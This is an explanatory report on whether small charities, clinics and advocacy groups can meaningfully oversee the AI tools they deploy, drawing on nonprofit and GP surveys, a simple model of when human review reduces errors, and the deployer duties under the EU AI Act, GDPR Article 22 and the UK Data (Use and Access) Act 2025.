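# Can organizations without technical staff meaningfully oversee the AI tools they deploy?

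## The organizations, their tools and what oversight means

Human oversight of an AI system means watching how people use it, judging its output, and overruling or stopping it when it goes wrong. Large companies and big hospitals can hand much of this work to engineers and statisticians. Small charities, clinics and advocacy groups rarely employ either. They subscribe to tools that outside companies built and usually cannot see how those tools work, but they still have to answer to the tenants or patients affected when a tool makes a mistake. A growing body of law in the EU, the US and the UK also requires some of them to supervise these tools.

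Oversight includes tasks of very different difficulty. Checking that a drafted letter has the right name on it takes a minute and no training. Finding out whether a scoring tool ranks disabled applicants too low requires records of many cases, some statistics and probably help from whoever built the tool. A charity director might do the first task well every day without knowing how to start the second.

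A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. A charity that uses an AI tool through a monthly subscription is a deployer, even if nobody there can program. The vendor is the company that supplies the tool. It writes the instructions for use, a document that covers the system's purpose, its limits and how to supervise it. It also chooses the defaults, meaning how the tool behaves if the customer changes nothing.

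### Three invented examples

This report uses three invented organizations as examples throughout. One is a housing charity with six staff and more applicants than homes. Its scoring tool reads each application and ranks the applicants by need, and a caseworker reviews the ranking before anyone gets an offer. If she moves a family up the list despite its score, she is making an override, which is a person's decision to replace or ignore the tool's output.

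Another is a clinic with two doctors. An AI note-taker listens to consultations and drafts the record, which the doctor then signs. The clinic also has a triage tool that asks patients about their symptoms and sorts the patients into urgent and routine. The EU AI Act attaches heavier duties to certain categories of systems, including those for emergency triage and hiring, and calls them high-risk systems.

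The last organization is an advocacy group. Its staff use a chat assistant for drafting and research, and they have given an AI agent access to the group's email. An AI agent takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, as well as producing text. This affects when a person can step in. The caseworker can step in between the ranking and the offer, and the doctor can do so before signing. But unless someone has set up the agent to wait for review, it can send a confidential letter to the wrong address before anyone has read it.

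### The tools in real organizations

General chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, are the most familiar of these tools. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports that Community Rebuilders, a housing and homelessness nonprofit in Michigan, gave Copilot to its team of about 60 for administration, grant applications and other drafting. It also describes Ask Aya, a public chatbot that the National Domestic Workers Alliance launched in 2025 to tell domestic workers about their rights and help them negotiate pay. A public chatbot is harder to watch than an assistant used by staff, because usually only the member of the public using it sees its answers. Ask Aya hands the conversation to a human at certain points.

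Clinics are the main users of AI note-takers, though two organizations in the Washington area have piloted one with supportive housing providers. Scoring and matching tools appear less often in accounts of the sector. The International Rescue Committee uses a matching tool to connect Syrian refugees in Jordan with jobs, but it is a large organization, with a budget of about $1.3 billion.

Some quite small organizations now use AI agents. Mobile Pathways, an immigration nonprofit with a budget of about $1 million, runs agents that follow every case continuously. The Catholic Extension Society, a US fundraising organization, has an agent that searches Outlook for emails that seem to contain invoices. *2026 Q2 State of the Nonprofit Sector* (Hopkins and Lammers, 2026) describes the result as a list of suggested priorities for the accounts staff, who decide what to do. The invented advocacy group's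 agent works in a similar inbox, but it can also send emails.

### How many use them

The best current survey of nonprofits was published in 2026 by NTEN, a nonprofit technology network, and the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits. It surveyed 917 nonprofit leaders and staff from several parts of the world. Respondents could skip questions, and some of the questions most relevant to oversight were answered by fewer than half of them. The survey report, by Wong and colleagues, gives the number of respondents behind each figure it charts.

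| What respondents reported | Share | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI is meaningfully integrated into their work | 4% | 722 |
| Their organization has yet to embrace meaningful opportunities to use AI | 70% | 722 |
| Their organization has written guidance on safe and responsible use | 38% | 403 |
| Their organization has a formal one- to two-year plan for AI | 8% | 340 |
| Clear guidelines would significantly help them use AI responsibly | 62% | 260 |
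| AI improved staff time or efficiency (US) | 59% | 291 |
| AI improved staff time or efficiency (outside the US) | 72% | 60 |

The 38% with written guidance is therefore about 153 respondents, and the 8% with a plan is about 27. If people more enthusiastic about AI were more likely to keep answering, both percentages are slightly too high. The 72% is the least certain figure because, even in a random sample of 60, chance alone could move it about 11 points either way. The gap between American and other nonprofits is therefore unreliable.

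A British survey covers organizations closer in size to the housing charity. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) reports that the Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 drew 807 responses, 71% of them from charities with incomes up to £1m. Of the charities that responded, 79% routinely use AI. Only 36% of the small ones have an AI policy, and 44% of all respondents take no action to manage AI risks. As use has grown, the share reporting a lack of trust in AI tools has risen from 15% to 35% in a year.

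One survey found that 79% of charities use AI, while in the other 4% of respondents found it meaningfully integrated. These figures are compatible because a charity where two people ask ChatGPT for help with grant applications counts in the first but not the second. Vendors' surveys tend to ask the broadest question. Virtuous, which sells fundraising software, and its partner Fundraising.AI surveyed 346 nonprofits and put use at 92%, counting AI-enabled tools of any sort, according to The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Embrace AI, But Little To Show For It So Far* (2026). The broad question is arguably the right one for oversight, since a tool can do harm without being meaningfully integrated, but the 92% figure doesn't show how much there is to oversee.

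The best evidence on clinic size is also British. For *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 UK general practitioners between 7 and 26 January 2026. They found that 52% used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in clinical practice, roughly double the share of a year before. But in practices with up to 5,000 patients, 74 of the 109 doctors surveyed (68%) did not use it. The survey used a convenience sample of doctors who used one professional website, and 109 is a small group, but the result is still a reason not to apply the national figure to a two-doctor clinic.

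Among the 522 users, 67% reported using ChatGPT and 46% reported using Heidi Health, a note-taking tool. About half used these tools to write letters, and 41% used them to document consultations as they happened. More than a quarter used them to suggest possible diagnoses, which can affect patient care more directly than writing letters.

American figures are higher, but they come from practices of all sizes. Harrop (2026), writing for MGMA, an association for medical practice managers, reports a poll of 4 August 2026 with 189 responses, in which AI played some part in patient visits at 83% of medical groups. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% used AI professionally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026). Community health centers, which serve many low-income patients, are more like the invented clinic. *AI Governance & Organizational Readiness*,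 a set of training slides by Loeffler and Lee (2026), charts a 2025 survey of these centers. The chart shows 38 for note-takers and no more than 9 for any other use, with 5 for the category that includes triage. It gives no unit or sample size, so it supports little beyond the ranking of uses.

### Who looks after the tools

In nonprofits, responsibility for AI often falls to one person or to nobody in particular. In the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, 57% of respondents said their organization had not named a group responsible for AI oversight. Wong and colleagues report this figure without giving its base. An earlier benchmark, from 2025, found that a single staff member makes the IT and AI decisions in 43% of nonprofits. It was produced by TechSoup, a supplier of technology to nonprofits, and is cited by Hopkins and Lammers.

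Standard advice fits such places badly. Loeffler and Lee recommend that health centers have a governance committee that approves every tool before use, a system administrator, an ethics officer, and "champions" among the staff who gather feedback. They add that in smaller organizations a single person may hold one or more of these roles. In the two-doctor clinic, one person would install the note-taker, assess its fairness, collect complaints about it and decide whether to keep it. The tasks are sensible enough, but the structure depends on different people checking each other, which can't happen when one person holds every role.

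Many boards also lack these skills. Respondents to the British survey rated a third of boards poor at AI skills, and 49% of small charities have no trustee with relevant digital expertise, according to ICAEW (2026), the chartered accountants' institute. Some charities' AI policies are out of date. Zoe Amar, the survey's co-author, said in an interview with Ballam (2026), in *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, that one can spot the policies charities wrote "in a panic after ChatGPT landed". Those policies predate agents and the AI features added to software that charities already have.

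### Four things an overseer may lack

An overseer needs technical knowledge, domain knowledge, authority and time. Organizations usually complain that they "don't have the expertise," without distinguishing which of these they lack.

Technical knowledge means knowing how AI systems are built, tested and measured. Small organizations mostly lack it and know that they do. In the British survey, 56% of charities worried about relying on AI tools because of a lack of skills, according to the survey's introduction, which The Wheel's *New Publication* (2026) reproduces. In the interim results, 55% of charities named limited skills and technical expertise as their biggest barrier to adopting AI. Amar (2026), in *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down*, notes that large and small charities share the problem, so size does not fully explain it.

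Domain knowledge means knowing the work the tool is for, such as medicine, housing or casework. Small organizations often have plenty of it. A caseworker knows that a family "staying with relatives" may be sleeping four to a room and have to leave by Friday, while an engineer reading the same form would probably see a family with somewhere to live. Wong and colleagues argue that frontline staff can help shape choices about AI without being AI experts, and that they are often best placed to name the most important risks. This is a judgment from advisers to the sector, not a measurement. The surveys cover digital skills but hardly touch on domain knowledge, so they make small organizations look less equipped than they are.

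Authority is the power to act on a doubt by overriding an output, changing a setting, stopping use of the tool or canceling the contract. The director of a six-person charity can do all of that in an afternoon, while a hospital nurse might need three meetings. But the director can only switch the scoring tool off, not make the vendor repair it. Some people inside an organization also lack this authority. Locum doctors, who fill in at practices for short periods, have the medical knowledge but usually little say over a practice's systems. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 47% of the locums who used generative AI used it for suggesting diagnoses, against 21% of the partners, who run the practices. The groups are small (66 locums and 226 partners), but a practice's partners could easily be unaware of which tools their locum uses.

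The fourth is time. Lack of staff capacity or of time to learn was a major barrier to AI adoption for 34% of organizations in the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, ahead of cost at 27%. The survey question covered adopting tools, not overseeing them, and time for oversight is likely to be harder to find because organizations buy these tools to save time. Community Rebuilders reports saving more than 15 hours a week in campaign season, which it used for calling major donors and planning with program staff. Those are good uses of the time, but checking the tool has to compete with them. Funding could pay for some additional staff time, but 69% of respondents reported no AI-related funding of any kind.

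These shortages call for different remedies. A course on how language models work won't give a caseworker more than four minutes per file, and extra time won't show a doctor how often the triage tool fails on patients she never sees.

### When oversight is meaningful

From here on, "meaningful oversight" means that the overseer can notice an important fault and act on it, and that the action improves the result. This definition depends on results, unlike "meaningful human review", a legal standard for a human check that could change the decision. A check might meet the legal standard and still leave people worse off.

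Most discussion concentrates on the condition about noticing, and with reason. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and experiments have measured how serious the effect can be. The person also has to notice the faults that matter. A doctor who corrects the spelling in every draft note but misses a wrong dose has not met this condition. The condition about acting fails for more mundane reasons, such as when an email has already been sent or a caseworker cannot find the form required to change a score.

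The last condition is the easiest to forget. Overseers can accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance). Suppose the housing charity's tool puts 10 of every 100 applicants in the wrong priority band. The caseworker reviews all 100, corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes, and changes 9 of the 90 placements that were right. Although she found and corrected real mistakes, the list now has 13 applicants in the wrong band instead of 10, because she missed 4 mistakes and added 9.

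More generally, let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With the numbers above, her review reduces errors overall only if she spoils fewer than about 1 in 15 of the correct outputs. This limit gets stricter as the tool improves. If the vendor reduces the tool's errors to 2 cases in 100 and she still catches 60% of them, she has to spoil fewer than about 1 in 80.

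This counts all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose the clinic's triage tool also errs in 2 cases out of 100, every error is a missed emergency, and a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent appointment. A doctor who catches 60% of the errors could wrongly upgrade almost a quarter of the other patients and still do more good than harm, provided the clinic had enough appointments. So whether a cautious reviewer helps depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. The doctor and the caseworker know more about that than the vendor does.

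Different people can meet the three conditions. An outside specialist might find that the scoring tool makes errors for a certain kind of household, the director might suspend it for those cases, and the caseworker might rank them by hand. The charity would then have meaningful oversight of that fault, even though nobody on its staff could have found it.

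## What the EU AI Act requires of a deployer

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds organizations in every member state without needing national laws to put it into effect. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the heavier duties before they began to apply and relaxed the rule on staff training. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both the old and new wording.

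The Act covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if the output of their tools is used in the EU. It does not cover a charity in Manchester that houses people in Manchester. If the housing charity, the clinic and the advocacy group were all in a member state, each would be a deployer, because the definition has no minimum size and excludes only personal, non-professional use. Their obligations would depend mostly on how the Act classifies each tool.

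### Which tools are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under EU safety law before sale, as many medical devices do. Or its vendor can intend it for a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, deciding who may receive public benefits and services, triaging emergency patients, or influencing how people vote.

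A system's classification depends on the purpose the vendor gives it in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A director can therefore start classifying a tool by reading the vendor's brochure. If the purpose is broad and includes even one use on the Act's high-risk list, the whole system is high-risk, according to *High risk AI in financial services*, the law firm William Fry's account of the Commission's guidelines.

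Those guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. In September the Commission's help site still described them as awaiting formal adoption, and no final version appears to have followed. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, adds that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. For now, the draft's examples are the best evidence of how regulators will read the law.

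The clinic's triage tool is a borderline case on the list route. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that the draft treats a system that prioritizes patients in an emergency department as high-risk. A chatbot that judges urgency in mental health crises could also be high-risk, but tools for managing appointments are not. When the clinic's tool labels a patient "urgent", it might mean that the patient needs an ambulance or only an early appointment. If the vendor advertises the tool for spotting emergencies, the clinic should treat it as high-risk.

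The product route probably covers it anyway. EU medical device law requires an outside assessment of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the assessed software carries a CE mark followed by a four-digit number identifying the assessing body. A doctor can look for that number without technical knowledge.

The note-taker is probably not high-risk. The draft excludes transcription tools for emergency calls from the high-risk list, which suggests that transcribing an ordinary consultation is excluded too. This could change if the vendor adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, because the note-taker might then be a medical device.

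Whether the housing charity's scoring tool is high-risk depends more on whose homes the charity is allocating than on the software. The entry on public benefits and services covers systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. *Recital 58* in the Act's explanatory preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mentions housing assistance among the services people seek from public authorities. If the city pays the charity to allocate social housing, the tool is probably high-risk. If the charity bought its homes with donations and chooses its own tenants, the entry probably doesn't apply to its use. But if the vendor also sells the tool to cities, the whole system would be high-risk on William Fry's reading, whoever uses it.

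An example in the European Commission's draft weakens an objection the vendor might make, that the charity's tool only ranks people and leaves eligibility to others. The Commission places a tool that identifies people in need of preventive care outside the entry only if nobody uses its output to "prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access" to the service, and the sole function of the charity's tool is to set priorities.

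The advocacy group's chat assistant and email agent are not on the list when staff use them for ordinary work. The list includes systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or people's voting behavior, such as a chatbot built to persuade voters before a referendum. That entry excludes tools that help organize a campaign but whose output voters never see, such as an agent that schedules volunteers.

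### A human reviewer does not change the class

The caseworker's review of every ranking does not take the charity's tool out of the high-risk class, even if the tool seems only to advise. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, quotes the draft's rule that a provider cannot call a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that this is because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. It also notes that the high-risk rules themselves require human involvement, so the caseworker's review is part of what the charity must do to comply.

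Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm and do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. How people use a system can help show that it fits one of these descriptions, but the draft interprets them narrowly. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or finances, and it is hard to see how a tool could rank families by need without it.

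A vendor that relies on the exemption has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before selling it. The charity can look the tool up there, and if it finds no entry it should ask the vendor why.

| Tool | Likely class | Main duties of the deployer | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's triage tool | High-risk if it triages emergencies or is a medical device that needs an outside check | Article 26; impact assessment if on the list | 2 December 2027 (list), 2 August 2028 (product) |
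| Clinic's note-taker | Not high-risk if it only transcribes and drafts | AI literacy | Already applies |
| Charity's scoring tool | High-risk if intended for allocating public housing | Article 26 and impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| CV-sorting tool in any of the three | High-risk | Article 26; impact assessment for some | 2 December 2027 |
| Advocacy group's chat assistant | Not high-risk in ordinary use | AI literacy; disclosure for some published content | Already applies |
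| Advocacy group's email agent | Not high-risk unless intended to influence votes | AI literacy | Already applies |

The Act places almost no duties on the group for its email agent, even though the agent can act without review. The Act's high-risk list classifies systems by the decisions they affect, so it does not cover the risk that the agent will leak a confidential letter.

### Becoming a provider by accident

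The Act calls the vendor of an AI system its "provider". Under Article 25, a customer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary tool so that it becomes high-risk. A small organization is most likely to do the last of these. Suppose the advocacy group asks its chat assistant to rank 200 job applications. If the vendor never offered the assistant for hiring, the group has arguably given it a new, high-risk purpose.

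The group would then have the same duties as a software company, including technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal conformity assessment. A six-person office could not meet these requirements. The original vendor would have to help by providing documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Typing one request into a chat window arguably hardly modifies a system's purpose, and Article 25 gives no test for deciding when it does. A court might well be lenient about a single afternoon's misuse. The group can avoid the question with a one-line rule that nobody uses the general assistant to rank or select people, and enforcing that rule takes no technical knowledge.

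### Duties that apply to ordinary tools

Article 4 applies to every deployer, whatever the risk of its tools. It covers AI literacy, which means the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The original text required deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The amended article requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and states that deployers need not guarantee a particular level in any individual.

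Measures still have to suit the staff's knowledge, the setting, and the people on whom the organization uses the tool. For the advocacy group's assistant, an hour with examples of invented citations and a written note of who attended might be enough. The scoring tool affects vulnerable families, so the caseworker needs more than that. The new wording is easier for a small employer to meet, because an employer can control whether it runs a course but not what everyone learns. It's also harder to enforce, because a course that taught nobody anything could arguably count as support. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

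The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission published guidelines on them less than two weeks earlier (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Most of the work falls on vendors, who must design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content.

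A nonprofit that commissions a public chatbot and launches it under its own name is a provider for this purpose, even if the chatbot is free. If the National Domestic Workers Alliance offered Ask Aya in Europe, the Alliance itself could have to tell workers that they were talking to a machine.

As a deployer, the advocacy group has to label deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. It also has to disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Unlike in classification, human review removes this disclosure duty, provided someone holds editorial responsibility for the text. For example, a briefing on rent law that the assistant drafts and the policy officer checks can go out without a label.

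### Running a high-risk system

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must take appropriate technical and organizational measures to use the system according to its instructions. In the clinic, this means one of the doctors has to read the triage tool's instructions and turn them into office rules. If the instructions exclude children under two, for example, the receptionist needs to know to book those patients by phone.

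The deployer also has to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not require a degree or a certificate. The caseworker's knowledge of housing counts toward competence, but whether it is enough depends on what overseeing the system requires. The article does not mention time, but support would be of little use to someone without time to do the oversight. The rule is awkward for the clinic when a locum is on duty alone, because the partners then have to give the locum both the training and the authority to overrule the triage tool.

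Where the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The charity controls its application form, and a caseworker can see that the form never asks how many people share a bedroom. She can have the question added if the tool can use the answer. It is harder for her to judge whether phone and paper applications reach the tool in the right proportions, and she may need help to know what those proportions are.

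Deployers must monitor the system based on its instructions, so if the instructions are vague, the monitoring duty is too. Where relevant, deployers must also pass what they learn to the vendor. The vendor must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies and stop it, among other abilities listed in Article 14(4).

Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, could help with monitoring. It allows deployers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data, such as disability or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The charity could use such data to check whether disabled applicants rank too low. But one of the strict conditions is that other parties must not receive or gain access to the data. Read literally, this prevents a charity without a statistician from giving the data to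 an outside one. The article does not require deployers to look for bias, so many small ones will probably not use this power.

### Stopping, reporting and telling people

If a deployer has reason to think that the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. The deployer does not need to prove or explain the fault first. If the tool marked two patients with chest pain "routine" in one week, that would surely be reason enough.

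The duty to suspend a tool when a problem appears suits a small organization best, since the person who notices the problem may also be the person who can switch the tool off. But if a clinic has let its own telephone triage lapse, suspending its triage tool means that nobody sorts the patients, and the doctors will be tempted to wait for more evidence before doing so. A paper-based fallback makes the legal duty much easier to meet.

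A separate rule covers serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination in the charity's rankings could therefore count even if nobody was physically hurt. The deployer must immediately inform the vendor first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the vendor, the vendor's own reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer. The Commission has drafted guidance on those rules and a reporting form, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The guidance covers what counts as serious and how to judge whether the AI system caused the incident.

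The reporting duty begins only when the deployer has "identified" an incident. A charity that keeps no record of what happened to the families at the bottom of the list will rarely identify discrimination, so it will rarely have to report any. The monitoring duty should prevent this, but only as far as the vendor's instructions tell the charity what to record.

Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A subscription tool's logs are usually stored on the vendor's servers, and the vendor has a matching duty to keep them. The charity should ask before signing whether it can download the logs, because a pattern among a few dozen applicants may take longer than six months to show.

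The last two everyday duties are to notify people. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them in the workplace. A deployer that uses a system on the Annex III list to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. The charity can do this with a sentence on its application form. This second duty does not cover a triage tool that is high-risk only as a medical device, although data protection law or medical ethics may well require the clinic to tell patients.

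If the city has delegated housing allocation to the charity, the charity may also have to register its use of the system. Article 26(8) requires public authorities to register their use of listed systems and not to use systems missing from the EU database. Article 49 extends the registration duty to "persons acting on their behalf".

### Are the vendor's oversight measures optional?

Article 14(3) gives vendors two ways to provide for human oversight, which they may combine. They can build measures into the system, such as a screen that requires a reviewer to record a reason, or they can identify measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", such as a second look at every low score. A 2026 paper on AI agents argues that deployers need not implement the second kind. If that is right, a charity that has bought a tool with a page of demanding oversight steps would not have to follow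 them.

The text gives the argument some support. Article 14 is among the requirements that vendors must meet, and it doesn't order deployers to do anything. The phrase "appropriate to be implemented" sounds more like a recommendation than a command. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign competent overseers, so one could say that this is their whole oversight duty and that the vendor's measures are advice on how to perform it.

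But this reading conflicts with the rest of Article 26. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to contain the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take appropriate measures to follow those instructions. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording assumes that the deployer will implement the measures and leaves it free to decide who does the work and how. If the instructions require a second review of every low score, the charity may choose which colleague does it, when and in what form, but it may not skip it.

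So the paper's claim is probably wrong for high-risk systems. The word "appropriate" in Article 26(1) leaves some room, so a regulator might accept an equivalent check from an organization that could not carry out the prescribed one, but the charity would be unwise to rely on that without asking the vendor first. The claim is correct for most AI agents in small offices because they are not high-risk. Article 26 doesn't apply to them, and the vendor's instructions bind the customer only as far as the contract says.

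Even on the stricter reading, the Act limits how much work vendors can push onto their customers by writing long instructions. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 9(5) also requires vendors, when reducing the risks of a high-risk system, to give due consideration to the technical knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. A company that sells to six-person charities can't reasonably design safeguards that need a data scientist if none of its customers employ one. If regulators enforce Article 9(5), it may help such customers more than any staff training could.

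### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies and private entities that provide public services, for nearly all systems on the Annex III list. The article also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, and it has no exemption for small organizations.

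The Act's preamble mentions healthcare, social services and housing as areas in which private entities provide public services. The housing charity would therefore probably have to carry out an assessment if its scoring tool is on the list, and another if it bought a CV-sorting tool. The clinic would have to carry one out for a triage tool on the list, but not for a tool that is high-risk only as a medical device. The advocacy group probably has no such duty, because it provides no public service in the ordinary sense.

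On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment, with a notice explaining who must use it and when. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template turns the headings of Article 27(1) into questions. For the charity they would come to something like this:

- How does the scoring tool fit into the way the charity allocates homes?
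- For how long will the charity use it, and how often?
- Which groups of people is it likely to affect?
- What specific harms could those groups suffer, given what the vendor has disclosed?
- How will the charity carry out human oversight according to the instructions?
- What will it do if the harm occurs, and how can people complain?

The caseworker could answer most of these questions better than an engineer. She knows that some applicants have no fixed address and that others rely on a teenage child to fill in the form. For the question about specific harms, she can imagine that the tool ranks such families too low, but she can't tell on her own whether it does, so the quality of her answer will depend on the information from the vendor.

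The charity has to send the completed template to the market surveillance authority and update the information when something relevant changes. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the vendor. It may also refer to its data protection impact assessment, a related exercise under EU privacy law, or copy the relevant parts. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and plans an online version. It also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems and promised to balance the participants by size, because a form that a ministry can complete may be too difficult for a charity.

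### Relief for small organizations

Most of the relief that the amended Act gives small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) is for companies that make AI systems. Small vendors may file simplified technical documentation and run a quality management system scaled to their size. Small deployers have the same duties under Article 26 as large ones, but they get official support with AI literacy, access to the Commission's help services, the freedom to organize oversight in their own way, and a lower ceiling on fines.

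A nonprofit may not count as an SME. The amended Act takes its definition of an SME from a 2003 Commission recommendation, which sets limits of 250 staff and €50 million in turnover (or €43 million in assets). All three organizations easily meet these limits. But the recommendation applies only to enterprises, which it defines as entities engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal form. A charity can therefore qualify, but only if it offers goods or services on a market.

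The clinic does so and should qualify. The housing charity has a good argument that it qualifies because it charges rent. An advocacy group that relies on donations and gives its work away has a weak argument. An organization can also lose SME status if public bodies control a quarter or more of its votes, so a charity with several city councillors on its board ought to check whether this applies.

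The difference affects the maximum fine. Under Article 99 of the Act as published in 2024, breaching a deployer's duties under Article 26 or the transparency duties in Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for most companies and the lower for SMEs. If the housing charity has a turnover of €400,000 and counts as an SME, its maximum fine is €12,000. If the advocacy group has the same income but does not count as an enterprise, its maximum on paper is €15 million.

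A sensible regulator would not fine it anywhere near that much, since penalties must be proportionate and authorities must consider the offender's size. The oddity is still worth fixing because it exposes the least commercial organizations. Article 99 sets no EU-wide maximum penalty for breaching the literacy or impact assessment duties, so national law determines those penalties.

### When the duties begin

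The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027 and the rules for high-risk products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until more appear, a small buyer has no official standard for judging whether a vendor has designed a tool that people can oversee.

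For medical devices, it is also uncertain how much the AI Act will require of vendors. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough for it to limit the Act's requirements. Those it may limit include the vendor's duties on instructions and oversight design, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The clinic could therefore have the same obligations but less help from the Act in meeting them.

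Older tools may be exempt for longer. The 2024 text exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules took effect, unless their design later changed significantly, and gave systems intended for public authorities a later deadline. The charity should ask its vendor when the scoring tool first went on sale and which updates would count as a significant change. Subscription software changes often, so an update that nobody at the charity notices could bring the tool under the full set of rules.

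## What US and UK rules require of a human reviewer

The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent and trained and to have authority, but it doesn't specify what they must look at before agreeing with a tool. Some US and UK rules on decisions about individuals are more specific. Under some, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a human reviewer takes a real part in it. Some also let a person who is refused a home or a job demand that a human reconsider the case.

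### GDPR Article 22 and the UK's 2025 Act

Both roles appear in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, which would surely include losing the chance of a home. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can usually still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

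Article 22 would offer little protection if a single click by an employee stopped a decision from being "solely" automated. Joint guidelines issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 therefore say that a token gesture doesn't count. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if the housing charity almost always follows its tool's ranking, producing the score may itself be an automated decision, even though a caseworker approves every offer.

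The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A UK organization may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, if it informs them, lets them put their case, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Housing applications often mention an illness or a disability, so a charity in Manchester would usually face those limits if it let the tool decide alone. This gives the charity a strong reason to make sure its caseworker has a meaningful role in the decision.

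Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organizations to consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. It also lets ministers make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't exempt small organizations.

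In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the tool's recommendation, consider all the available input data, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to disagree. It also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO put this guidance under review when the Act became law in June 2025 and promised new guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice, so a charity should check which version is current.

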